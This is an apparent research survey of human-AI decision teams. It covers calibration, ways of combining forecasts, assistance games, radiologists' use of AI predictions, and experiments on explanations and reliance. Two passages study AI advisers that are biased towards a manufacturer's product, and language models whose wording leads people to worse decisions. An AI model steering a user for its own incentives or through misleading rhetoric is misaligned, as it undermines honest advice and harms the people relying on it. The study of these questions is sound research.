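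The best possible combination of the AI's and the person's predictions provably stays calibrated for the AI's groups but, in general, not for the person's. Suppose the AI gives every patient a 50% risk. The doctor can distinguish two equally common kinds of patient, of whom 90% and 10% are ill, so she says "ill" for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The system can't tell from her answer which kind a patient is, so its best forecast for every patient she calls ill is 82%, the share of them who are ill. That is too low for the first kind and far too high for the second.

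A popular way to combine a doctor's answer with an AI's forecast treats her answer as new evidence and weighs it by her past error rates. This works if she and the AI rely on different information, but otherwise it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI correctly estimates from a radiograph that a patient has a 70% chance of being ill. The doctor looks at the same image and says "ill", as she has in the past for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The method then multiplies the odds of illness by four and raises the forecast to 90%, although the true risk is still 70%.

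Nalisnick and colleagues tested this method by combining 28,997 image classifications by 145 people with those of a classifier whose calibration they varied. The best-calibrated classifier never produced the best team. It did so in a simulation where the person saw only a patient's age and sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the AI saw only the image.

Delegating each case to one member of the team avoids having to merge answers, but whoever assigns the cases must know where each member is more accurate. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on one kind of radiograph. The doctor is right 95% of the time if she knows the patient well and 60% of the time if she doesn't, and each happens equally often. A system given only the radiographs estimates her accuracy at 77.5% and assigns every case to the AI, so the team is right 80% of the time. If the system could also identify the patients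 she knows well, the team would be right 87.5% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that delegation is optimal only if the system can pick out exactly the cases in which the person is more likely to be right. As the doctor's expertise becomes more fine-grained, the system needs more of the information she has, and eventually it may hardly need her.

Peng and colleagues proved that no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining calibrated forecasts is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse of the two forecasters. The agreement theorem can guarantee a match with the better forecaster because it assumes a different kind of calibration. Suppose 30% of the patients to whom the AI assigns 30% are ill, and 60% of those to whom the doctor assigns 60%. We can infer very little from this about how many of the patients who receive both forecasts are ill. Conversation calibration requires the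 doctor's forecast to be right for exactly those patients.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when the human's and the AI's errors are too strongly correlated, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. They only sketch the proofs.

### Conversations with several biased advisers

The agreement theorem assumes that both sides report their estimates honestly. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study whether a user can do well by consulting several AI systems that have their own aims.

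Suppose a doctor has to prescribe one of two drugs, and each manufacturer offers an AI adviser. Each adviser values the patient's health but gets a bonus when she prescribes its own company's drug. Exactly one adviser always gets the bonus, so the average of the two advisers' utilities equals the doctor's own utility plus a constant. In general, Collina and colleagues require some weighted average of the advisers' utilities to be within ε of the user's, apart from a constant.

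They prove that in every equilibrium, where no adviser could gain by changing only its own strategy, the user then gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. In the example, ε is zero. Suppose the doctor sometimes prescribed the worse drug and lost 0.1 on average. If either adviser switched to telling her everything, she would always prescribe the better drug. The bonuses would still add up to the same total, so the advisers' combined utility would rise by 0.2. At least one of them would therefore gain from the switch, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

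This argument requires the doctor to recognise that one adviser has become honest, act on what it says, and prescribe the same drug whichever adviser it was. Formally, she knows every adviser's rule for conducting a conversation, plans the best way to question all of them, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If she listened only to the adviser with the better-known brand, the other would gain nothing by becoming honest.

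Collina and colleagues also prove two versions that require less of her. In one, she truthfully reports how good she currently thinks each action is, without planning her questions, and finally chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The guarantee requires that an aligned adviser could teach her roughly what every action is worth, not just which is best. In the other, she evaluates each adviser in advance and uses only the one that gives her the highest expected utility. This needs no further assumptions about the information and resembles how a hospital might buy software, but the evaluation has to measure how well she would do with each adviser.

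Their experiments test the assumption about the advisers. In opinion surveys, for example, a weighted combination of language models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did. The experiments also simulated the competition with a user who picks the best adviser, and her utility was always at least as high as the theory predicts. Neither test shows whether real users would choose well.

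### Learning to work with an assistant

Messages in an agreement protocol only inform, whereas the person's actions in an assistance game must both inform the assistant and get her own work done. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* presents algorithms for this situation, with a benchmark of 63% of the best joint reward. These algorithms prescribe what both the person and the assistant do.

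In each round, the person has some need that only she knows, and she takes one of a fixed set of actions. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. A joint plan specifies what she does for each need and how the assistant responds to each of her actions. The assistance regret after T rounds is

α × (total reward of the best fixed joint plan in hindsight) − (total reward they actually received),

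where α is the fraction of the best plan's reward that serves as the benchmark, here 1 − 1/e.

The factor comes from the difficulty of finding a good plan. Suppose the person has k buttons that do nothing except signal to the assistant. The assistant has to choose k responses that together meet as many of her needs as possible. A simple method is to keep adding the response that meets the most unmet needs. Each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best choice, so after k additions at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the best result than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has a fast randomised algorithm. Few computer scientists believe this. The limit would therefore apply even to a pair with no trouble understanding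 each other.

To get the guarantee, the person has to do the following in every round:

1. Recall all her needs from previous rounds.
2. Use them to simulate a central planner that chooses a plan for both sides.
3. Take the action that this plan prescribes for her current need, whether or not the assistant has learned its part yet.

The planner solves an optimisation problem with one variable for every pair of human and assistant actions. It uses random numbers in a way that rarely changes the plan, because frequent changes would force the assistant to keep relearning. In the faster version, whose regret grows as √T, the person also has to announce each change by encoding the assistant's new instructions in her own actions. While she does this, her actions may not suit her current needs.

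The assistant's task is simpler. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each action the person can take, and the only information it needs is its own options and the reward. But a real assistant often cannot observe the reward, because it cannot measure how satisfied the person is.

The bounds also contain factors for the number of actions, which make the bounds very weak at realistic time scales. With five human actions, five responses and hidden constants of 1, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until about two trillion rounds, and the √T bound nothing until about 260 million. The algorithms may do much better in practice, but the theorems don't prove that they will.

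The proof splits the regret into the central planner's shortfall and the loss from the assistant's delay in learning each new plan. If the person doesn't follow her algorithm, only the bound on the second part still holds. It implies that the assistant will, over time, respond almost as well as possible to what she actually does, provided that her habits rarely change. This is an inference from the proof, and it guarantees much less than the full proof does. Suppose she has five equally common needs, each with its own correct response, and always presses the same one of five buttons. The assistant can do no better than to learn one response, which is right 20% of the time. If she used a different button for each need, it could always be right.

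The guarantee also requires her needs to be independent of what she and the assistant have done before. Suppose a person has 20 possible needs and 19 buttons, and her needs shift towards whatever the pair currently handles worst. Some fixed plan would have met at least 95% of her needs, so the guarantee would promise 63% of that, or about 60%. But the paper proves that, in the worst case, no pair of learning algorithms can meet more than half of her needs on average. The same problem arises in a milder form when a person changes what she asks for because the assistant keeps getting it wrong.

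### A receiver who starts out wrong

The people in these models may have to learn how an assistant behaves, but they know what their own evidence and needs mean. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who misjudges the evidence at first and improves with use. An algorithm chooses which evidence she sees, and she makes the prediction.

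In their example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk from up to three tests. The correct weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she relies far too much on the first test. Because the test results are independent and on a common scale, her average squared error is the sum of a² for every test she doesn't see and (a − h)² for every test she does, where a is the correct weight and h is hers.

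| Tests she sees | Error for the first patient | Error once she has learned the correct weights of these tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1400 | 0.1400 |
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.0900 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

Seeing a test improves her predictions only if the weight she gives it is between zero and twice the correct weight. The first test is the most informative, but seeing it makes her predictions worse than seeing no tests at all. If the algorithm never shows it to her, though, she will never learn to use it.

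If she learns a test's correct weight after using it once, showing her all three tests reduces her total error when there are at least three patients. If each use moves her weight only a tenth of the way to the correct one, there must be at least 14 patients. The best policy also depends on how much the designer cares about later patients. If each patient counts less than about 90% as much as the one before, it is best never to show this slower learner the first test.

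Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can always do as well by showing the same set of tests every time as by starting with familiar tests and introducing harder ones later. If a test is worth teaching at all, waiting only delays the benefit. They also prove that the best set becomes more informative as the designer becomes more patient or the person learns faster.

These results hold for many ways of learning, but they all assume that the weight a person gives a test moves closer to the correct weight with each use and eventually reaches it. Noti and colleagues do not specify what feedback would produce this learning. A doctor who never hears which patients turned out to be infected may never learn the correct weight for the first test.

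Most of Noti and colleagues' results also assume that the algorithm is given the person's initial weights and how fast she learns, but they show that it can tolerate some error in these estimates. If the tests differ greatly in value, it will probably still choose the right ones, and if they differ little, a wrong choice does little harm. But assuming that someone learns when she doesn't can be a serious mistake. In the example, the algorithm would show the doctor all three tests for every patient, and her error would stay at 0.2525, compared with 0.14 if she had ordered no tests.

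## How well do these models describe people who receive AI advice?

Experiments can test the belief step and the choice step separately. When researchers know a person's goal and what she can see, her actions show how well a model describes her choices. When they ask her for probabilities, her answers show how she forms beliefs. Both kinds of experiment have found that people make errors the Boltzmann model leaves out.

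### Mistakes that people repeat

The standard Boltzmann model treats a person's errors as independent of each other. Suppose a commuter can take route A or route B, B's utility is higher by 1, and β = 1. The model predicts that she takes B on 73% of mornings. If she then takes A four days in a row, which has a probability of only 0.5% under the model, it still gives B a 73% chance on the fifth day.

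Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use a similar example to argue that people are more consistent than this. They apply the Boltzmann formula to a person's whole policy instead of to each separate choice:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy).

A person's current choices are then evidence about her later ones. In a simplified version of the example, 73% of commuters usually take B, the rest usually take A, and each commuter takes her usual route nine days out of ten. If a commuter takes A four days in a row, the chance that she takes A on the fifth day is 90% under this model.

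Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game where two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal is known and each game lasts about three minutes. At each moment, a model had to predict a player's next action from the game so far. For their own model, they trained a neural network to produce many different policies that score well, using no human data. They then trained a second network on 50,000 simulated games to predict a player's next action from that player's past actions.

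In all three kitchens tested, the standard Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's play.

However, most of the players' actions were "stay", or doing nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. Even a version with no information about the goal seemed to rival the new model until Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions. Without them, the standard model did better, though still worse than the new one. So the standard model's poor score comes partly from failing to predict pauses, and not only from people's habits.

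Lowering β would not solve the problem. In the commuter example, even β = 0 gives A only a 50% chance. In Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan already used the lowest β at which the simulated players scored noticeably above zero.

People depart from the assumption that errors are independent. A guarantee about a single decision can still hold if error rates across people follow the formula. Over many decisions, an assistant that knows the person's goal can learn their habits and correct for them, but one that doesn't know the goal may mistake a habit for a preference. In Laidlaw and Dragan's tests, assistants trained with the new model worked better with a simulated human partner than assistants trained with the standard one, but giving them a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference. The recorded players were working with other people and received no AI advice.

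### How radiologists use an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs directly, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They reported the probability of each abnormality and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays, and its predictions used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and looked at fifty examples of its predictions.

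Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists how likely each abnormality was and counted it as present if the average exceeded 50%. By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with an abnormality from those without. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's would have outperformed 86% of them.

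Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But the radiologists' average error, the gap between their reported probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1, did not improve. The predictions helped when the AI assigned an abnormality a low probability and did harm when it assigned an intermediate one. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4.0%.

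To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's rule:

log-odds with the AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds).

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. A Bayesian gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own (d = 1), but counts only what the AI's evidence adds to hers. The rule that best fitted the radiologists' behavior had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and ignored the fact that they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

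Treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own judgment can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 60%, and the AI says 40%. If the AI usually gives about 70% for X-rays that look like this to her, its 40% is a reason to lower her estimate. But she takes it as further evidence of disease because it is twice the base rate, and the fitted rule raises her estimate to 65%.

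Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by where the AI's evidence would lead someone who treats it as independent but otherwise weighs it correctly. The table shows how the AI's predictions changed the average error in each group:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Observed change | Change for a Bayesian | Change under the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
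| Moves the right way, no further than a Bayesian | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 |

Averaged over the three groups, the AI raised the error by about 0.002, while Bayesian updating would have lowered it by about 0.077, a reduction equal to roughly a third of the radiologists' overall average error of 0.22. The fitted rule correctly predicts the direction of the change in every group but underestimates the size of the changes.

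The guarantee that free information does no harm holds when people's only error is to give the AI too little weight, but it fails when they ignore the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who makes only the first error never makes a worse decision because of the AI. Her belief moves towards the Bayesian answer but stops short of it, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the change is correct.

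A lower β cannot account for either error, because the reported probabilities themselves were wrong. Lowering β also affects all evidence equally, but the radiologists discounted the AI's evidence by about three quarters and their own by about an eighth.

Lack of effort is not an obvious explanation either. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, and a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect. However, they may have spent some of the extra time reading the predictions, so they could still have examined the X-ray less closely.

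The Bayesian figures are estimates based on the assumption that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the AI capture everything in her reading of the X-ray that is related to the AI's prediction. The specialists' verdict could also be wrong, although the results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues kept only the clear cases.

Results varied widely around the averages, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same data and found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This gives some support to theories that require calibration instead of full rationality, although knowing how often you are right is a much weaker property than the conversation calibration in the agreement theorem.

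### Counting the same evidence twice

"Correlation neglect" is economists' term for the failure to allow for overlapping evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when it makes advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each average equally reliable readings of some quantity, and the person already has a fraction λ of the AI's readings. She knows how accurate she and the AI are, but thinks their errors are unrelated.

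Precision is one divided by the variance of an error. If her prior knowledge, her own readings and the AI's have precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A, her average squared error with the AI is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error she expects to make, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, her error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Suppose a doctor has eight readings and the AI has four, three of which are also hers. Her general knowledge of patients is worth as much as her eight readings, so τ₀ = τ_H = 1, τ_A = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. Her average squared error is 0.500 alone and rises to 0.520 with the AI, because she counts the three shared readings twice. A Bayesian who knew about the overlap would reach 0.489. If only one of the AI's four readings were hers, double counting would matter much less, and her error with the AI would be 0.440.

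Amin and colleagues prove that the AI always helps such a person if she already has at most half of its evidence. If she has more than half, the AI helps only if τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). In the example, this threshold is 1, twice the AI's actual precision. But an AI with a precision of 1 would only be as precise as the doctor's own readings, and a more precise AI would perform best on its own, so with this much overlap, the doctor using the AI never outperforms both the doctor alone and the AI alone.

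This model leaves out the radiologists' other error, which was giving too little weight to the AI's evidence. If the doctor gives that evidence only 26% of its proper weight, as the radiologists did, her average squared error falls from 0.520 to 0.491, almost as low as the Bayesian's. The underweighting offsets most of the error from double counting. Training her to trust the AI fully, but not to allow for the overlap, would therefore make her less accurate.

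Growing trust in an AI is hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The weight people give an AI's advice can therefore shift a great deal with use, and a model that keeps this weight fixed can't represent that change. It is unclear from these figures whether the radiologists became better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

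Correlation neglect violates the assumption that the receiver knows how her evidence is related to the AI's. A receiver who neglects the correlation counts shared evidence twice, so she becomes overconfident and her choices look more decisive than her evidence justifies. Lowering β would be the wrong correction, because a lower β predicts less decisive choices.

### The same weight in every case

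Even someone who gives an AI the right weight on average can give it the wrong weight in particular cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesise that people tend to use "naïve advice weighting", which means averaging their own prediction with an algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they know something valuable that the algorithm doesn't.

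Suppose a shop manager and an algorithm both forecast weekly sales. In an ordinary week, the algorithm correctly forecasts 100 and the manager forecasts 120. In the week of a local festival that only she knows about, she correctly forecasts 160 and the algorithm again forecasts 100. If she always takes the midpoint, she forecasts 110 and 130, which is off by 10 in the ordinary week and by 30 in the festival week. Any other fixed weighting reduces one error and increases the other. A rational receiver would follow the algorithm in ordinary weeks and rely on her own forecast in the festival week.

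A constant weight is harmless in Amin and colleagues' model, where the quality of each side's evidence never varies, but harmful when that quality does vary, as it does for the doctor who knows some of her patients well and others hardly at all. The error is again in the belief step, because Bayes' rule gives more weight to more reliable evidence. A lower β would not reproduce the manager's error, because it would make her decisions more erratic, whereas her forecasts are wrong in a predictable direction.

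### What wording adds

All the models so far assume that only the information in a message matters. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a language model can give accurate information in words that lead people to worse decisions. Its experiment collected 939 responses from 162 people, using 363 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered a question, read a language model's analysis of it and could then change their answer.

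Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the eight models tested, 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
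| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |

With fewer than 120 responses per model on average, each percentage point is about one response, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Developers have since released stronger models.

Participants also explained why they had changed their answers. Cheng and colleagues attributed 58.9% of the explanations they coded to authority bias, because participants said they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. But deferring is often sensible for someone who is right less than half the time. The models were right in 65.0% of trials, so participants who had always copied them would have scored higher than 57.5%. When participants were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the correct answer only 36.4% of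 the time. Like the radiologists, these participants gave the AI too little weight overall.

Other explanations suggested that people had fixed on a striking phrase or feared missing something serious. In one case, a patient had earwax but heard well. The analysis suggested that he might have unnoticed hearing loss, and the participant then abandoned a correct answer. But that suggestion is a medical claim, so its content may have misled the participant as much as its wording did.

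The evidence about biases is weak for other reasons too. Cheng and colleagues recruited participants online and relied on their own reports of medical training. They inferred the biases from explanations that participants wrote after learning the correct answers. No group answered twice without AI, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they thought again. Each analysis combined an answer with reasons, so the experiment doesn't show what the reasons added.

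To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues gave all the models the same facts to present and used copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 as simulated readers, instructing some to reason like Bayesians and others to show common biases. The two kinds of reader disagreed on 1.1% of questions after reading GPT-5.1's texts and on 16.0% after reading the Tülu SFT model's. But the test did not fully separate wording from information. A rational reader should score the same on texts that convey the same facts, yet the simulated Bayesian reader's scores ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%, so either the texts differed in content or the reader was not rational.

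If wording does change decisions, the rational and Boltzmann-rational models share a false assumption. "Helps 70% of patients" and "fails to help 30%" carry the same information, so both models predict the same choices after either phrase, whatever the value of β. A separate β for each phrase could match how often people make mistakes, but it could not explain why people who read a phrase tend to choose one particular wrong answer.

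## Do explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad?

If an explanation makes AI advice more convincing, people will probably follow it more often. This helps them only when the advice is better than what they would have decided alone, and measuring how often they agree with the AI doesn't show whether it was. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, sometimes with advice from GPT-4. The AI was wrong in 4 of every 20 cases. In those cases, participants gave the same wrong answer 71% of the time when they saw its verdict and 53% of the time when they didn't. The advice added only about 18 percentage points, so the 71% figure alone would overstate how much participants overrelied on the AI.

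Asking people how much they trust an AI doesn't show how much they rely on it, because they may have to rely on a system they distrust. Many researchers therefore try to measure appropriate reliance, which usually means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments since 2018 that measured this from people's decisions. Changes such as adding explanations had positive effects in seven of them, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

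### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, people are judged by outcomes they couldn't have known. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this definition also leads to contradictions. If people do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow it too little. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people follow it too much.

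Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person's answer differs from the AI's. They define the person's reliance level as the share of these cases in which she chooses the AI's answer. The appropriate level is the one a rational receiver would have if she saw the case and both answers and picked the answer more likely to be right.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and in each case exactly one of them is right. The AI is right about 45 of the 50 patients with clear images and 15 of the 50 with blurred images. A rational receiver follows the AI on the clear images and the doctor on the blurred ones, and is right about 80 patients. But she also accepts 5 wrong recommendations and rejects 15 right ones, and all 20 would count as failures under the usual definition.

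Now suppose the doctor can't tell which cases suit the AI and follows it in 70 of the 100 cases, chosen at random. She is right about 54 patients, 26 fewer than the rational receiver. Guo and colleagues split this shortfall in two by asking how well a rational receiver would do if she also had to follow the AI 70 times. She would follow it on all the clear images and 20 of the blurred ones, and be right about 72 patients. The doctor's reliance loss, from following the AI too often overall, is therefore 80 − 72 = 8 patients. Her discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is 72 − 54 = 18. (Guo and colleagues divide both by 20, the rational receiver's gain over always following the AI.)

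If a warning made this doctor follow the AI in only 50 cases, still chosen at random, her reliance would be at the appropriate level, but she would be right about 50 patients instead of 54. Reducing her overreliance helps only if she also learns to tell good advice from bad.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the part of Bansal and colleagues' experiment that used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more than a rational receiver would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance only a little. Nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. With the hotel reviews, by contrast, people had less discrimination loss when they were told the classifier's accuracy than when they were shown a heatmap, and about the same reliance loss.

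The main estimates of the discrimination loss are probably too high, because the simulated rational receiver could memorise individual cases. But Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases.

### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

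Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. This comparison could miss a modest benefit, because the experiments with explanations differed from the others in many ways. But it makes a large benefit across most tasks unlikely.

Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on several tasks. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. With photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone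 and 90% with the AI. Someone who followed the AI at random would score between her own accuracy and the AI's, so people could have reached 69% on the reviews without being able to tell good advice from bad, but they could not have reached 90% on the birds that way.

The same researchers have since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents that search for experiments involving generative AI, read the papers and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People again did better with an AI than alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In these, people working with an AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

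In this analysis, experiments with explanations did show larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The result doesn't show that explanations help people judge advice. The AI was usually better than people in the decision tasks, so explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to follow the AI more often, as with the hotel reviews. Better evidence would be a smaller shortfall against whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, and the paper doesn't report one for explanations.

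### Following right and wrong advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% interval: 0% to 33%). Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 65.4%, still well below the 75% people would have achieved by always following the AI.

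Most of this gain could have come from following the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right advice by 4.7 points and with wrong advice by 2.3, but the gap between these increases could easily be due to chance. If agreement had risen by the overall average of 4.1 points for both, accuracy would still have risen by about 2 points, compared with the actual 2.9.

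The experiment also varied whether people saw two separate assessments from the AI, one from the car's photographs and one from its specifications. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants still followed the overall advice more when they saw that the assessments agreed, and seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. On average, the extra detail made them more likely to follow the advice both when it was right and when it was wrong.

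Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the tone of an explanation affects how much people rely on an AI's prediction and how accurate their own predictions are. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

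An exploratory analysis suggested that the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. But the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if agreement had risen by five percentage points equally for right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have risen by only two.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In their first study, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then either a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised network. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly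 changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

An AI's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how far to trust it when it disagrees with you. The researchers had told the students that the AI was about 76% accurate, which makes 49.8% look like clear underreliance. But the paper also analyses 206 trials in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's, and its figures imply that the AI was right in only 108 of them. Always switching to the AI's answer would have given 52% accuracy in these trials, hardly more than the 50% that the students achieved.

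In *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), 208 people assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. The language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants either used its verdict or asked for more research, and everyone could check the verdict against the two documents behind it. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

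The table compares how people responded to right and wrong advice in four of these studies and in a second task from Cohen and colleagues, which used LSAT questions. In each pair, the first figure is for advice without an explanation and the second is for advice with one. For the praise task, the figures for right advice are calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Study and explanation | Followed right advice | Avoided the error when the AI was wrong |
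|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, praise, written reasons | 83.0% → 86.5% | 29.2% → 22.6% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices, written reasons | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Warren and colleagues, claims, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, claims, reasons for uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 64.5% → 67.9% |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles, written reasons or heatmap | 64.8% → 62.0% | 33.7% → 33.7% |
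| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions, written reasons | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. But in the first three rows, the explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. The explanation of uncertainty tended to make them slightly less likely to accept either. The LSAT questions were the only case where people clearly got better at both using right advice and correcting wrong advice.

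The explanations in the fact-checking study did reduce how many documents people opened. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that read explanations. Those two groups made decisions about as good as the first group's, as one would expect if explanations mainly save effort. Because everyone had access to the documents, the study doesn't show how much the documents themselves helped, but it suggests that people check sources more when they are easy to access. According to Warren and colleagues, people in an earlier study clicked on at least one link to a source only 22–28% of the time, whereas 64% of their own participants opened every document.

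### Why the law school questions were different

In the LSAT study, 80 students answered ten questions each, and ChatGPT-5 was right on six of the ten. Students who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its reasons were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI's own 60%. Of the 24-point gain, 16 points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones.

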